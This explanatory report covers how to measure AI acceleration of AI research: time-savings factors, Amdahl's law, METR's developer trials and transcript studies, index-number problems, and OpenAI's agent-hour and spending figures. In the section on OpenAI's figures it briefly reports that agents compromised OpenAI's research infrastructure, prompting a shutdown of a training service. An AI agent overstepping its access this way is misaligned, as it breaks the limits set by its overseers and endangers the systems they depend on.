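# Measuring AI acceleration when autonomous agents do the research work

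## What does it mean to say that AI speeds up research?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building new AI systems and improving existing ones. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to hand parts of that work to their own models. If the models help, better models should arrive sooner, and those should help even more. To measure this acceleration, we first have to decide whether we are measuring the speed of a task, a researcher or a whole laboratory.

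### What researchers do, and with what

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for the research institute Epoch AI about how they spend their days. Their work starts with deciding what is worth trying and designing an experiment that could settle whether the idea works. Building the experiment means writing code, putting together a dataset and fixing bugs. The experiment then runs on a cluster of specialised chips, where somebody has to allocate machines and watch for crashes. Afterwards, researchers analyse the results and tell colleagues about them, mostly in conversation (papers were often an afterthought). When a bug or a strange result appears, the researcher returns to earlier steps, guessing at the cause and running a smaller experiment to test the guess.

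Six of the eight stressed how much the choice of topic and early planning matter, but these steps in the chain took little dedicated time. Engineering and debugging took most of the hours. All eight expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation. The early gains would therefore come in the work that takes the most time, which is not obviously the work that determines whether a project succeeds.

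Four inputs go into the chain: people, data, compute (processing power) and, more recently, agents. An agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a code editor and a compute cluster to carry out a multi-step task without a person approving each step. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track several of these inputs directly, including the number of researchers, how they divide their time, and the share of R&D spending that goes on compute. Agents need compute to run, and more if they launch their own training experiments, so using them leaves less for other work. Three of Owen's interviewees saw this as a possible obstacle, suggesting that laboratories might prefer to use spare compute on experiments and bigger models rather than on agents.

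### Task, researcher, laboratory

If AI tools let a researcher produce code eight times as fast, her coding tasks have a speedup of 8. Her total output rises by less, because she also reads, plans, discusses ideas and waits. The rate at which the laboratory's models improve rises by even less, because progress depends on compute as well as labour, and her tools did not increase the compute.

Kwa (2026), writing at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, put numbers on this. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase as in 2021–2024. Kwa supposes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and that AI helps with nothing else. He then applies Cobb-Douglas, a standard production function from economics, which gives

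U = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

where U is the growth in one researcher's output, M the growth in code and β the share of working time that went on coding before AI. For the laboratory he borrows an estimate from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which R&D speed grows as labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. If compute stays constant, 2.83 shrinks to 1.77.

The exact values deserve only modest trust. Kwa says the conclusion is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree. AI may write longer code for the same function, and some of the new code may have little value. His central estimate of the researcher's speedup is about 2.5. But the speedup will shrink from coding to the researcher's whole job, and again to the laboratory's progress, as long as coding is only part of the job and labour is only part of what drives that progress.

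Figures reported from inside a laboratory vary just as widely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusually close access to the company, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, staff who used the most capable internal model rated themselves around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Over the year from October 2025, Anthropic's models improved at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by a capability index that combines many benchmarks into a single score per model.

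Part of the gap comes from the baselines. Staff compared their productivity with what it would be without AI, whereas METR compared the models' progress with that of earlier years, when researchers already had some AI help. Part of the gap may also come from people misjudging their own productivity. On METR's estimate, a year of progress now takes a little over six months, not the one month a reader might infer from the figure of 12 alone.

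### The time-savings factor

For a single task the usual measure is the time-savings factor:

time-savings factor = time the task would take without AI ÷ human time it takes with AI

A job that takes four hours without AI and one hour with it has a speedup factor of 4. A factor below 1 means that AI slowed the person down. This measure has an advantage over counting finished tasks, because a count isn't very informative when the tasks differ greatly in importance. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* gives the example of a developer who writes ten code changes in a day, of which nine are minor documentation edits and one is critical to the infrastructure.

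A stopwatch gives the bottom of the fraction. The top is a counterfactual, and somebody has to estimate it or run an experiment.

METR ran the best-known experiment in early 2025, when AI was still mainly an assistant. It recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers described each task they planned to work on, METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it, and they recorded how long it took. Without random assignment, people would use AI on the tasks that suit it, and a comparison of tasks done with and without AI would mostly reflect that choice.

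With AI, the tasks took 19% longer, a time-savings factor of about 0.84. METR (2026), restating the result a year later, gives a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to make them faster. *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, a Complex Systems podcast episode with one of the researchers, cites predictions of a 24% to 40% improvement in speed. Even afterwards, the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, a gap of nearly 40 percentage points from the measured result.

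Kwa reports that the ten developers who completed tasks under both conditions produced between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Counting lines of code would therefore have shown a gain, even though the tasks took longer.

The trial's measurement of AI is now out of date. It used models from the generation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Kwa attributes part of the developers' misjudgement to inexperience with AI. By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier, although its second experiment could not produce a reliable figure. The trial's warning about self-reports is still a reason to be careful with the figure of 12 from Anthropic's staff, even if those staff know their tools far better than the developers of 2025 did.

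An easier way to estimate the factor is to use records of people working with AI. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. Another AI model read a compressed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the parts that succeeded. METR measured the time each person spent by adding up the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. The resulting factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13.

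METR treats those figures as a soft upper bound on the gain in productivity. The transcripts leave out everything people did without the agent, and the model's estimates were mostly higher than the 34 human estimates METR had for comparison. People also did some of the work, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks", only because the agent made it easy. In a sample of eight code changes from one person, 3.5 were work the person would otherwise have skipped.

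### From a task to a working day

Even an accurate factor for one task does not carry over to the whole job. The arithmetic is old. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run in parallel, so that the remainder sets a limit on the gain. The rule that bears his name works for any job of which one part gets faster:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

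Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that AI speeds up, and s is the speedup of that part. Suppose coding takes 60% of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, so p = 0.6 and s = 10. Ten hours of work used to include six hours of coding. The coding now takes 0.6 hours and everything else still takes four, so the same work takes 4.6 hours, an overall speedup of about 2.2. Even if coding took no time, the work would still take four hours, for a maximum speedup of 2.5.

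In this formula, p is the AI-assisted work's share of the time everything would take without AI, which is easy to confuse with its share of the time actually spent. METR's transcript study gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours with Claude Code, at a time-savings factor of 4, and four hours in meetings. The four hours of coding replaced sixteen hours of work by hand, so the whole load would have taken twenty hours without AI. That makes p = 0.8 and the speedup 2.5, which is METR's own figure. Setting p to 0.5 because coding took half of the actual day would give a speedup of 1.6.

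Amdahl's law also assumes that the list of tasks stays the same, but people do more of a task when it gets faster. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and code changes, which take an hour each. AI then halves the time for a code change. The old day's work, four of each, now takes six hours, which is a gain of 33%, as Amdahl's law gives for p = 0.5 and s = 2. But if the engineer still works eight hours, split as before, they finish four documents and eight code changes. That work would have taken twelve hours without AI, so measured this way the gain is 50%.

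The gain in value normally lies between the gain on the old tasks and the gain on the new tasks. It is 41% if value is the square root of documents times code changes, as in METR's example. For a speedup this modest, the choice of definition hardly matters. But in METR's second example, where AI makes code changes five times as fast, the gain is 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks. Similarly, Kwa's 2.83 is well above the 1.8 that Amdahl's law gives if coding takes half the time and becomes eight times as fast, because his researcher still spends half the day coding and produces more code.

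A time-savings factor estimated from transcripts belongs at the high end of such a range, because it is based on the tasks people chose once they had AI. The ordering holds only if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly, which the 2025 developers evidently did not know. METR (2026) surveyed AI users about speed and value in separate questions.

### Assisted and delegated work

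The 2025 trial timed people who stayed with their tasks from start to finish. Working this way with AI help is assisted work. In delegated work, a person hands the task to an agent and comes back later, if at all. Chan and colleagues describe degrees of automation ranging from AI that only suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out the whole research process.

In one of the test tasks that Owen showed his interviewees, for example, a researcher has the code and trained weights of a language model. The model relates each word of a text to the others through a mechanism called attention, which takes a lot of computation when texts are long. She wants to replace attention with sparse attention, which relates each word to only some of the others. Then she has to finetune the model, training it a little further so that it adjusts to the change, and measure how well it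 performs.

If the researcher does the job as assisted work, she has to stay at her desk. She asks a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar function, and accepts some suggested lines of code and rejects others. She decides herself which words to relate to which. When the program crashes, she pastes in the error message and tries the proposed fix. She starts the finetuning, sees the model's error falling too slowly, changes a setting and starts again. The job might take her one day instead of two, a time-savings factor of 2.

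When a researcher delegates the same job to an agent, she starts by writing half a page of instructions that specify the model, the sparse attention pattern, the amount of compute and the evaluation. The agent edits the code, launches the run, fixes its own crashes, and finetunes and evaluates the model. It may also try four other patterns that nobody requested. By morning it has written a summary. She may check the code behind it or just glance at the final score. The job might take forty minutes of her time and eleven hours of the agent's.

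The two versions can produce the same table of results and still leave her knowing different things. One of Owen's interviewees argued that writing the code yourself and keeping track of every decision is part of doing good research on something new. Four others brought up reliability, and all said that someone would have to check an unreliable AI's work, which could use up the time it had saved.

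In 2024, six of the eight expected AI mostly to assist with research over the next five years, with no significant task fully automated. But in an August 2025 company survey, 132 Anthropic engineers said they could already fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks, mainly tedious ones (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). According to The Indian Express, METR's November 2026 assessment was that much of the acceleration at Anthropic still came from people using models as research assistants, with "some signs" that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more.

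## Why does time saved stop working when agents run the experiments?

In assisted work, the time-savings factor compares how long one person takes to do a task with and without AI. This comparison breaks down when she delegates the task to an agent. She may spend the day on something else while the agent works. She might never have done the task by hand, and the agent's result may differ from what she would have produced. Some of these changes raise the factor and others lower it, so no single correction will fix it.

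### Several agents at once

Suppose a researcher supervises four agents for an eight-hour day and divides her attention equally among them. Each agent finishes one task with a human-equivalent time of six hours, which is how long a skilled person would need to produce the same result without AI. Each task takes two hours of her attention, so the time-savings factor is 6 ÷ 2 = 3. But each task also takes the full eight hours to finish, so the factor by elapsed time is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75, as if AI had slowed her down.

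When a person does one task at a time, attention and elapsed time are nearly the same. Here they differ by a factor of four because there are four agents. Elapsed time matters to a colleague waiting for one of the results, but attention is the better measure of the researcher's output over the day. She got through 24 hours' worth of work in eight hours, a speedup of 3, but a study that timed her tasks one by one could easily report a speedup of 0.75.

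Some participants in METR's second experiment with software developers, which began in August 2025, said they struggled to report how long a task had taken because they often worked on something unrelated while the agent was busy (METR, 2026). Developers who count the waiting time will report longer times for the same work than those who leave it out. In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) wrote that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on time per task.

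METR's transcript analysis of February 2026 deals with the problem by counting the person's time only once. If somebody typed in four sessions during the same ten-minute window, METR still counted ten minutes and not forty. Among the seven staff members, those who ran more agents mostly had higher factors:

| Staff member | Average agents running, including subagents | Time-savings factor | Hours per active day with Claude Code |
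|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.74 | 11.6 | 11.3 |
| B | 1.57 | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| C | 1.48 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| D | 1.25 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| E | 1.29 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| F | 1.38 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| G | 1.07 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

Staff member A organises his work around running agents in parallel. He writes detailed plans and instructions for checking the results, and an agent may then run for one to three hours without him. He often has more than ten terminal sessions open. He sometimes uses a loop that repeats the same instructions to an agent until the agent finishes. This can inflate the count of running agents if the agent has nothing left to do.

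The table can't show that concurrency causes the higher factors, because it covers only seven people and A spends far more time with the tool than anyone else. But the analysis does point to a flaw in METR's early-2025 trial. Developers worked through their tasks one at a time, which left little room for one of the main benefits of an agent, that the person can do something else while it works.

### When human time shrinks towards zero

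If the agents improve and each of the same four tasks takes only 15 minutes of the researcher's attention, the factor rises from 3 to 6 ÷ 0.25 = 24, but the four results still arrive by the same evening. At five minutes per task the factor would be 72, and at zero minutes it would be undefined.

She has gained seven free hours, and their value depends on how she uses them. If she spends them on ordinary work by hand, she gets through 24 + 7 = 31 hours' worth of work in the day, which is 29% more than the 24 she did before, while the factor has gone up eightfold. If she starts more agents, she may gain a lot more, until she runs out of compute or good ideas. If she waits for the agents to finish, she gains nothing. The factor for the four tasks is 24 in all three cases.

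The factor would also be 24 if the agents had not improved and she had stopped checking their work. Review time belongs in the denominator, so skipping review raises the factor.

The most extreme session that METR examined had a factor of 196. The user sent two messages asking the agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification, and the AI judge estimated that this would have taken a person 785 minutes. The factor therefore implies that the user spent about four minutes on it, but that figure is an estimate. For this part of the analysis, METR split each ten-minute window equally among the sessions in which the user was active. If the user had typed in no other session at the time, the same rule would have given at least ten minutes and a factor below 80.

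Staff member A's mean and median factors per session were fairly close overall, so a few outliers probably do not explain his high score. But the analysis had to leave out sessions in which no person took part, which are the purest cases of delegated work.

The denominator is incomplete even for the remaining sessions, because half an hour spent reading an agent's output without typing adds nothing to it. In a note on the limitations of its time horizons (the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate), METR (2026) says an estimate of research speedup has to include the time people spend prompting, waiting, checking output and writing code themselves. It suggests measuring this time with screen recordings or detailed logs from the code editor. It also warns against assuming that halving the interventions halves the human labour, since a more capable agent will probably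 fail in more complicated ways.

### Work nobody would have done by hand

Now suppose the tasks change, and the researcher asks an agent for ten extra analyses that would each take a person four hours. The calculated time saved is 40 hours. But before agents, the laboratory would have been willing to spend at most 20 minutes of staff time to get each analysis, or about 3.3 hours for all ten, so the calculation overstates their value twelvefold.

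Economists call this an index-number problem. To compare the cost of living in two years, a statistician has to choose a basket of goods and price it in both. If she chooses the old basket, she misses the benefit people get from switching to goods that have become cheap. If she chooses the new basket, she treats people as though they would have bought all of it at the old prices. For AI, the goods are tasks and the prices are hours. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, write the two gains as

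gain on old tasks = Σ t₀x₀ ÷ Σ t₁x₀

gain on new tasks = Σ t₀x₁ ÷ Σ t₁x₁

where t₀ and t₁ are the hours a task takes without and with AI, x₀ and x₁ are the numbers of each task that people do before and after they have AI, and Σ adds up over all the tasks. A factor computed from agent logs uses the second formula, because the logs contain only the tasks people chose once they had agents.

Suppose each of the ten analyses now takes the researcher five minutes instead of four hours. She used to do none of them, so the time saved based on her old tasks is zero. Based on her new tasks, it is 10 × 3 hours 55 minutes, or about 39 hours. The actual gain is the area under her demand curve, a graph of how many analyses she would want depending on how long each one takes. She wants none at four hours each and all ten once the time falls to 20 minutes. As it falls further, to five minutes, she gains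 15 minutes on each analysis, for a total of 2.5 hours. Cunningham and Whitfill point out that the estimate based on new tasks can exceed the true gain by an arbitrarily large factor.

An earlier draft of *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) compares this to turning lead into gold. Suppose an invention cuts the price of gold by 99%. Measured by what people buy today, the invention is worth almost nothing, because hardly anyone spends much on gold. But if people later spend 1% of their income on things made of gold, the same gold would have cost their entire income at the old price. Measured by what they buy then, the invention has nearly doubled their income.

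Cunningham supposes that he spends five minutes a day on literature reviews with ChatGPT, and that they would have taken eight hours without it. By that measure, he now does 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. He thinks his real gain is far below a doubling, since AI mostly helps him with things he would not otherwise spend time on.

The extra work still has some value. Kwa lists some barely useful code that METR's staff have produced with AI, including a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete redo of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. He infers a minimum value for such code from their choice to produce it when they could have done core work instead. AI speeds up most of his colleagues less than 25-fold on this code, so code that would take an hour to write by hand takes them more than 1/25 of an hour with AI. It should therefore be worth at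 least 1/25 of an hour of core work.

The same reasoning gives a ceiling. If a person did not do the task before AI, it was presumably worth less than the time it would have taken. So its value lies somewhere between the time it takes with AI and the time it would take without, and the ratio of those two numbers is the time-savings factor itself. For a new task with a factor of 2, we know its value to within a factor of 2. For the ten analyses the factor is 48, and we know correspondingly little about their value. **For new work, a higher factor means that we know less about the value of the result.**

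Both bounds assume that people choose sensibly. Kwa notes that coding with AI can be fun, so people may do too much of it. People can also underrate a task they have never tried, and one of the ten quick analyses may reveal an error that invalidates the whole project.

People often use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. According to METR, Anthropic's staff said in an internal survey that this was true of 27% of the work they did with Claude. The METR staff member with eight code changes would have skipped some of them without AI, and those made up about 47% of the estimated time that all eight would have taken without it. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of how much engineers spend on AI, collected 44 descriptions of work that respondents had done in the previous month only because they had an agent.

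Sorting tasks into categories does not solve the problem. Anthropic estimated that its Claude chatbot raises overall productivity by roughly 17%, on the basis that people use it for about 11% of work tasks and that it makes those tasks five times as fast (0.11 × ln 5). METR objects that people may be shifting towards the easy work within each category. Claude may well make translating a single paragraph five times as fast, but that does not mean that AI speeds up all of a professional translator's work fivefold. If people shift enough within categories, AI can greatly speed up the tasks in the logs while adding very little value.

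### Asking about value instead

One response is to ask people about value directly. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI and how much AI had changed the value of their work. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on which of three value questions METR used.

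The difference is in the direction that the index-number argument predicts, though METR was surprised that it wasn't larger. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the working week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without it. If AI doesn't speed up the rest of the week's work, the speedup is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even though the website may add very little to the academic's research.

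The value figures are still opinions and come from an unrepresentative group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR examined seven respondents who had reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

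A survey about value covers what individuals accomplish with AI. METR notes that it does not capture autonomous research contributions or changes in how a company organises its work. Even accurate answers would therefore leave out some of what agents do.

### A different result, at someone else's expense

The time-savings factor also assumes that the result is equally good with and without AI. Some developers in METR's second experiment said that the quality of their code, the amount of documentation and the number of tests they wrote differed depending on whether they could use AI. The factor understates the gain if the agent's version has better tests, and overstates it if that version contains a bug that surfaces later. A person who writes the code herself has a fair chance of noticing such differences as she works.

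*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of teams that build agents for software engineering, found that a developer may appear faster while creating extra review and maintenance work for colleagues. One organisation's AI-generated code grew from about four million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, a 45-fold increase, but the interviewee could not put a monetary value on it. Some teams resorted to informal signs of success, such as whether employees had more time to use the company swimming pool.

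A much larger dataset shows a similar pattern. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University analysed records of 300 million work events at more than 700 software companies, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. After companies introduced AI agents, lines of code rose by 30% on average, but there was no statistically significant change in the rate at which they closed tasks and major features. The average time from submitting a code change to merging it rose by 49%, the share of changes that reviewers sent back for correction nearly doubled, and the share of employees who took part in review rose by 14%. Other things may have changed at these companies over the same period, and a longer wait for approval is not the same as more hours of review. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that time saved writing code becomes time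 saved for the company.

Surveys of time saved can miss this transfer. Respondents in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* estimated only how many hours their own tool had saved or added. That estimate excludes the time they spent on colleagues' AI-generated material and the mental effort of working with agents. Among technical users, 31% said agents had increased their cognitive load and 51% said agents had reduced it. Of 67 answers about the causes of lost time, 49% described wrong or low-quality output and 18% described verifying output.

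### METR's second experiment

METR's August 2025 experiment had nearly all of these problems. Fifty-seven developers, 10 from the original trial and 47 new, worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. Their median experience was ten years. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and less mature. As before, METR randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI.

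METR estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. The corresponding time-savings factors are about 1.22 and 1.04. Both intervals include no effect and a small slowdown. The estimate from the original trial was a 19% increase in time per task.

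METR considers these results very weak evidence about the size of the improvement since early 2025. It believes the true speedup was probably larger.

Time saved stops working partly because tasks run in parallel. METR calls the recorded times unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. A developer who counts the time spent waiting for an agent makes AI look slow. Leaving it out gives a better estimate of the developer's own effort, but the figures are then not comparable with those of a colleague who counts it. And if the developer fixes a second bug while the agent works on the first, comparing times for the first bug misses the gain.

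Some developers said that they attempted different kinds of tasks when they had agents, choosing work that suited the tools. Because of this task substitution, an experiment could estimate either the gain on tasks they would have done anyway or the gain on tasks they choose when an agent is available. In its later survey report, METR says that the developers in both of its experiments plausibly chose tasks somewhere in between. Randomisation makes the comparison fair for each task on the list, but does not show which of the two gains the list represents.

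Between 30% and 50% of the developers also said that they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided anything that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 hours by hand, which excluded tasks that AI would speed up by a factor of 10. Others did not complete the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI, and one developer completed none of them. Some people declined to take part, probably partly because pay had been cut from $150 to $50 an hour.

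In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the published data to estimate how much this selection could matter. The speedup was 6% overall. It was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save them at least an hour, 5% on the rest, and 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD estimated that if half of the relevant tasks and developers were missing, and their gains were at the high end of those in the data, the speedup would be about 20%.

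That is far less than the threefold speedup in METR's survey. But TFD stresses that the calculation cannot truly correct for the missing data, and the missing tasks could be quite different from the ones developers submitted. The calculation also uses the same recorded times, so the problem of concurrency remains. The reanalysis is a reason to doubt that selection alone hides an enormous gain on ordinary tasks, but it provides little evidence about the gain for a developer who runs ten agents.

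In February 2026, METR announced that it would change the design. Shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, might persuade people to follow the rules. METR could also set the tasks itself so that developers couldn't choose them, but the result would then depend on which tasks METR chose. It could also have each developer use AI for every task or for none. Developers could then run several agents and arrange their work as they liked, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would take part, and an effect would be harder to detect with the same number of developers. METR also plans to keep using transcripts, surveys and tests of what agents can do alone.

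### Forgetting how long the work used to take

All these designs need to establish how long the work would take without AI. A researcher who did similar work by hand last month can make a reasonable guess. After a year of delegating it, she has nothing recent to compare with, and a new colleague may never have done it by hand. One developer in METR's experiment compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Measuring the time with an experiment also becomes more expensive as AI improves, because METR has to pay for the extra hours people spend working without it.

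The developers of early 2025 misjudged the effect of AI even though they still had fresh memories of working by hand. METR's survey gives another reason to doubt such estimates. METR asked respondents how long it would have taken them to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and what fraction of the value they could have delivered without it in the same time. Someone who says the work would have taken twice as long should also say they could have delivered half the value. METR found a meaningful discrepancy between the two sets of answers.

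Respondents also looked back to March 2025 and estimated their gain then at 1.3. METR's trial, which was running that month, found a slowdown. The two results don't contradict each other, because the groups were different and the survey was about value, but they give little reason to trust people's memories.

The evidence from inside the AI companies is similar. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also considered the later Slack polls, in which staff reported twelvefold productivity, very weak evidence.

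Estimates can come from an AI judge instead of human memory, as in the transcript analysis. The judge's estimates there were on average within a factor of two or three of the human estimates, and the two sets had a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. But the human estimates were also guesses. If people overestimate how long their work would have taken by hand, a judge that agrees with them will too.

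The judge also has faults. METR instructed it to count failed work as zero, but it tended to count work as successful if the user left the session without complaining, which is normal in delegated work. It could not detect when a user started a new session to retry failed work. It also estimated how long the work would take a generally experienced engineer, whereas METR's staff specialise and would often have been faster. When several of them estimated their own factors for a few days, all their answers were below the estimates from the transcripts. The author thinks the method can distinguish people working 10 times as fast from people working 100 times as fast, but does not claim much more precision.

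### Where time saved still works

Time saved is still worth measuring for assisted work. In the early-2025 trial, developers did not seem to change their tasks in response to AI, so METR thinks that gains in speed and gains in value plausibly coincided. The developers could record their time without deciding how to count an agent's hours. They also did similar tasks without AI during the same weeks, so METR did not need to rely on their memories.

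When AI speeds up work only slightly, the estimated overall gain also depends little on how well one part of the work can substitute for another. Suppose AI makes half of a person's work 1.1 times as fast. Cunningham calculates an overall gain of 4.8% if that half is useless without the rest, and 5.0% if the two halves are fairly good substitutes. If AI instead makes a tenth of the work five times as fast, the same two assumptions give gains of 8.7% and 40%.

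The engineer in the previous section divides the day equally between documents and code changes. When AI made code changes twice as fast, it made little difference whether we measured the gain on the old tasks or the new ones. If AI makes code changes 24 times as fast in METR's example, the gain is 1.9 on the old tasks, 12.5 on the new ones, and 4.9 in value.

Time saved remains informative as long as a person works on one task at a time, would have done that task anyway, has recently done similar work by hand, and checks the result before counting it. When she starts a second task while the agent works on the first, it becomes unclear how much time each task took. When she takes on work only because the agent makes it easy, time saved no longer measures value.

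The same tool can be used for both assisted and delegated work. All seven people in METR's transcript analysis used Claude Code. Staff member G averaged barely more than one running agent and had a factor of 2.1, which is close to assisted work, while staff member A was well into delegated work. A gain can also be large even when time saved is a poor measure of it. Kwa's case for a large gain at Anthropic still stands because it starts from how much code people produce, not from time saved.

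Most researchers will do both assisted and delegated work in the same day, and it is a mistake to average the two. Suppose a researcher spends seven hours on assisted work with a time-savings factor of 2, and one hour supervising agents with a factor of 24. The assisted work would have taken her 14 hours by hand and the delegated work 24 hours, so her factor for the day is 38 ÷ 8 = 4.75. Nearly two thirds of those 38 hours come from the one hour of supervision, where the time-savings factor is least reliable.

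## What do agent-hours and agent spending tell us?

The simplest alternative to measuring time saved is to measure how much the agents work. A laboratory can get this from its own logs, without asking anyone how long a task would have taken by hand. An agent-hour is one hour of one agent running, whatever it produces, and eight agent-hours make an agent-workday. To calculate spending, the laboratory multiplies the number of tokens (short pieces of text) its agents read and write by a price per token. Both figures measure the inputs to research.

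### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has published figures for both agent-hours and agent spending. *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reported that in mid-August, agents worked 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in the company's research organisation. Before June, agents ran for less time in total than people worked. The sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November), gave figures for October.

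| Measure | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day |
| Daily use by the median researcher | over $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $23,000 |

The dollar figures are what inference, the computation a trained model does to produce its output, would cost at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. Much of the increase was very recent. The September figures were $1,500 for the median researcher and $11,000 at the 90th percentile, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*.

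On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison reproduced OpenAI's chart of the median researcher's daily use in dollars. Use stays near zero through February, reaches about $50 in April and $150 in June, levels off into July, and then climbs to roughly $600 by late August. Willison wondered what had caused the jump in late July.

The median researcher's agent use roughly quadrupled during weeks when an important part of OpenAI's research had slowed down. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training because it had discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Compute for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, fell sharply while teams adapted to the new restrictions. Some of the extra agent work may have gone into adapting.

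### Who and what OpenAI counts

OpenAI uses "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including some people who build infrastructure, manage projects or otherwise support the work. The median researcher in these figures may therefore not be someone who designs experiments. OpenAI also says its counts cover most but not all agent use, because the tools change quickly.

An agent can start subagents to do parts of its task. If it starts five and each runs for an hour, the log may show five or six agent-hours from one request after one hour. OpenAI says it includes subagents when it counts how many agents a researcher runs at once. It doesn't say whether the 3.1 ratio includes them, although eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cites another outlet, MLQ, as saying that it does.

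The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2* (2026) reports that more than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says that over 10% ran at least 16. A peak may last only a few minutes. The October average of 5.7 agent-workdays is 45.6 agent-hours a day, equivalent to fewer than two agents running around the clock.

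### Two ratios with different denominators

The two runtime figures, 3.1 in August and 5.7 in October, aren't directly comparable. In August, OpenAI divided the agents' time by the time people worked. The October figure is per calendar day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), so it also averages over weekends, when agents can run but most people don't work.

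Suppose a researcher works five eight-hour days a week. At 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, her agents log 39.9 agent-workdays in a week, or about 8.0 for each day she works. Measured per day worked, as in August, agent use would therefore have risen from 3.1 to 8.0, a factor of 2.6 instead of 1.8.

The conversion is consistent with OpenAI's disclosure that, before June, agents ran for less time than people worked. Runtime in May was about 0.5 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, which converts to 0.7 per human workday, below one as expected. But the result depends on how OpenAI measures human labour. If the researcher works 60 hours a week and OpenAI counts all those hours, she works 7.5 standard workdays a week and the October ratio is only 5.3.

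Anthropic instead counts the agents running at once, about 30,000. This snapshot doesn't show how long they ran. If 30,000 agents ran day and night, they would log 90,000 agent-workdays every day. If the number were that high for only one hour a day, that hour would account for 3,750 agent-workdays. To compare Anthropic with OpenAI, we would need the average number of agents running over a whole week and the number of hours people worked that week.

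### What runtime misses

*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), describes a hypothetical in which four agents together log about 25 hours during a researcher's day. The runtime would be the same whether they implemented five useful experiments, implemented three and followed two dead ends, or spent much of the time retrying things that failed.

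Failed runs can also take longer than successful ones. Suppose agents complete five tasks in two hours each and give up on five others after six hours each. Half of the tasks succeeded, but the successes took only ten of the 40 agent-hours. So although OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, we can't conclude that 46% of the runtime was useful.

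Agents also spend time waiting. An agent that watches a 20-hour training run might log 20 agent-hours, while a person who checked the same run for five minutes every hour would spend 100 minutes on it. OpenAI lists monitoring runs among the kinds of work for which agent use rose notably between January and August. Its September report doesn't specify whether it counts the time an agent spends waiting for a job to finish, which could change the total substantially.

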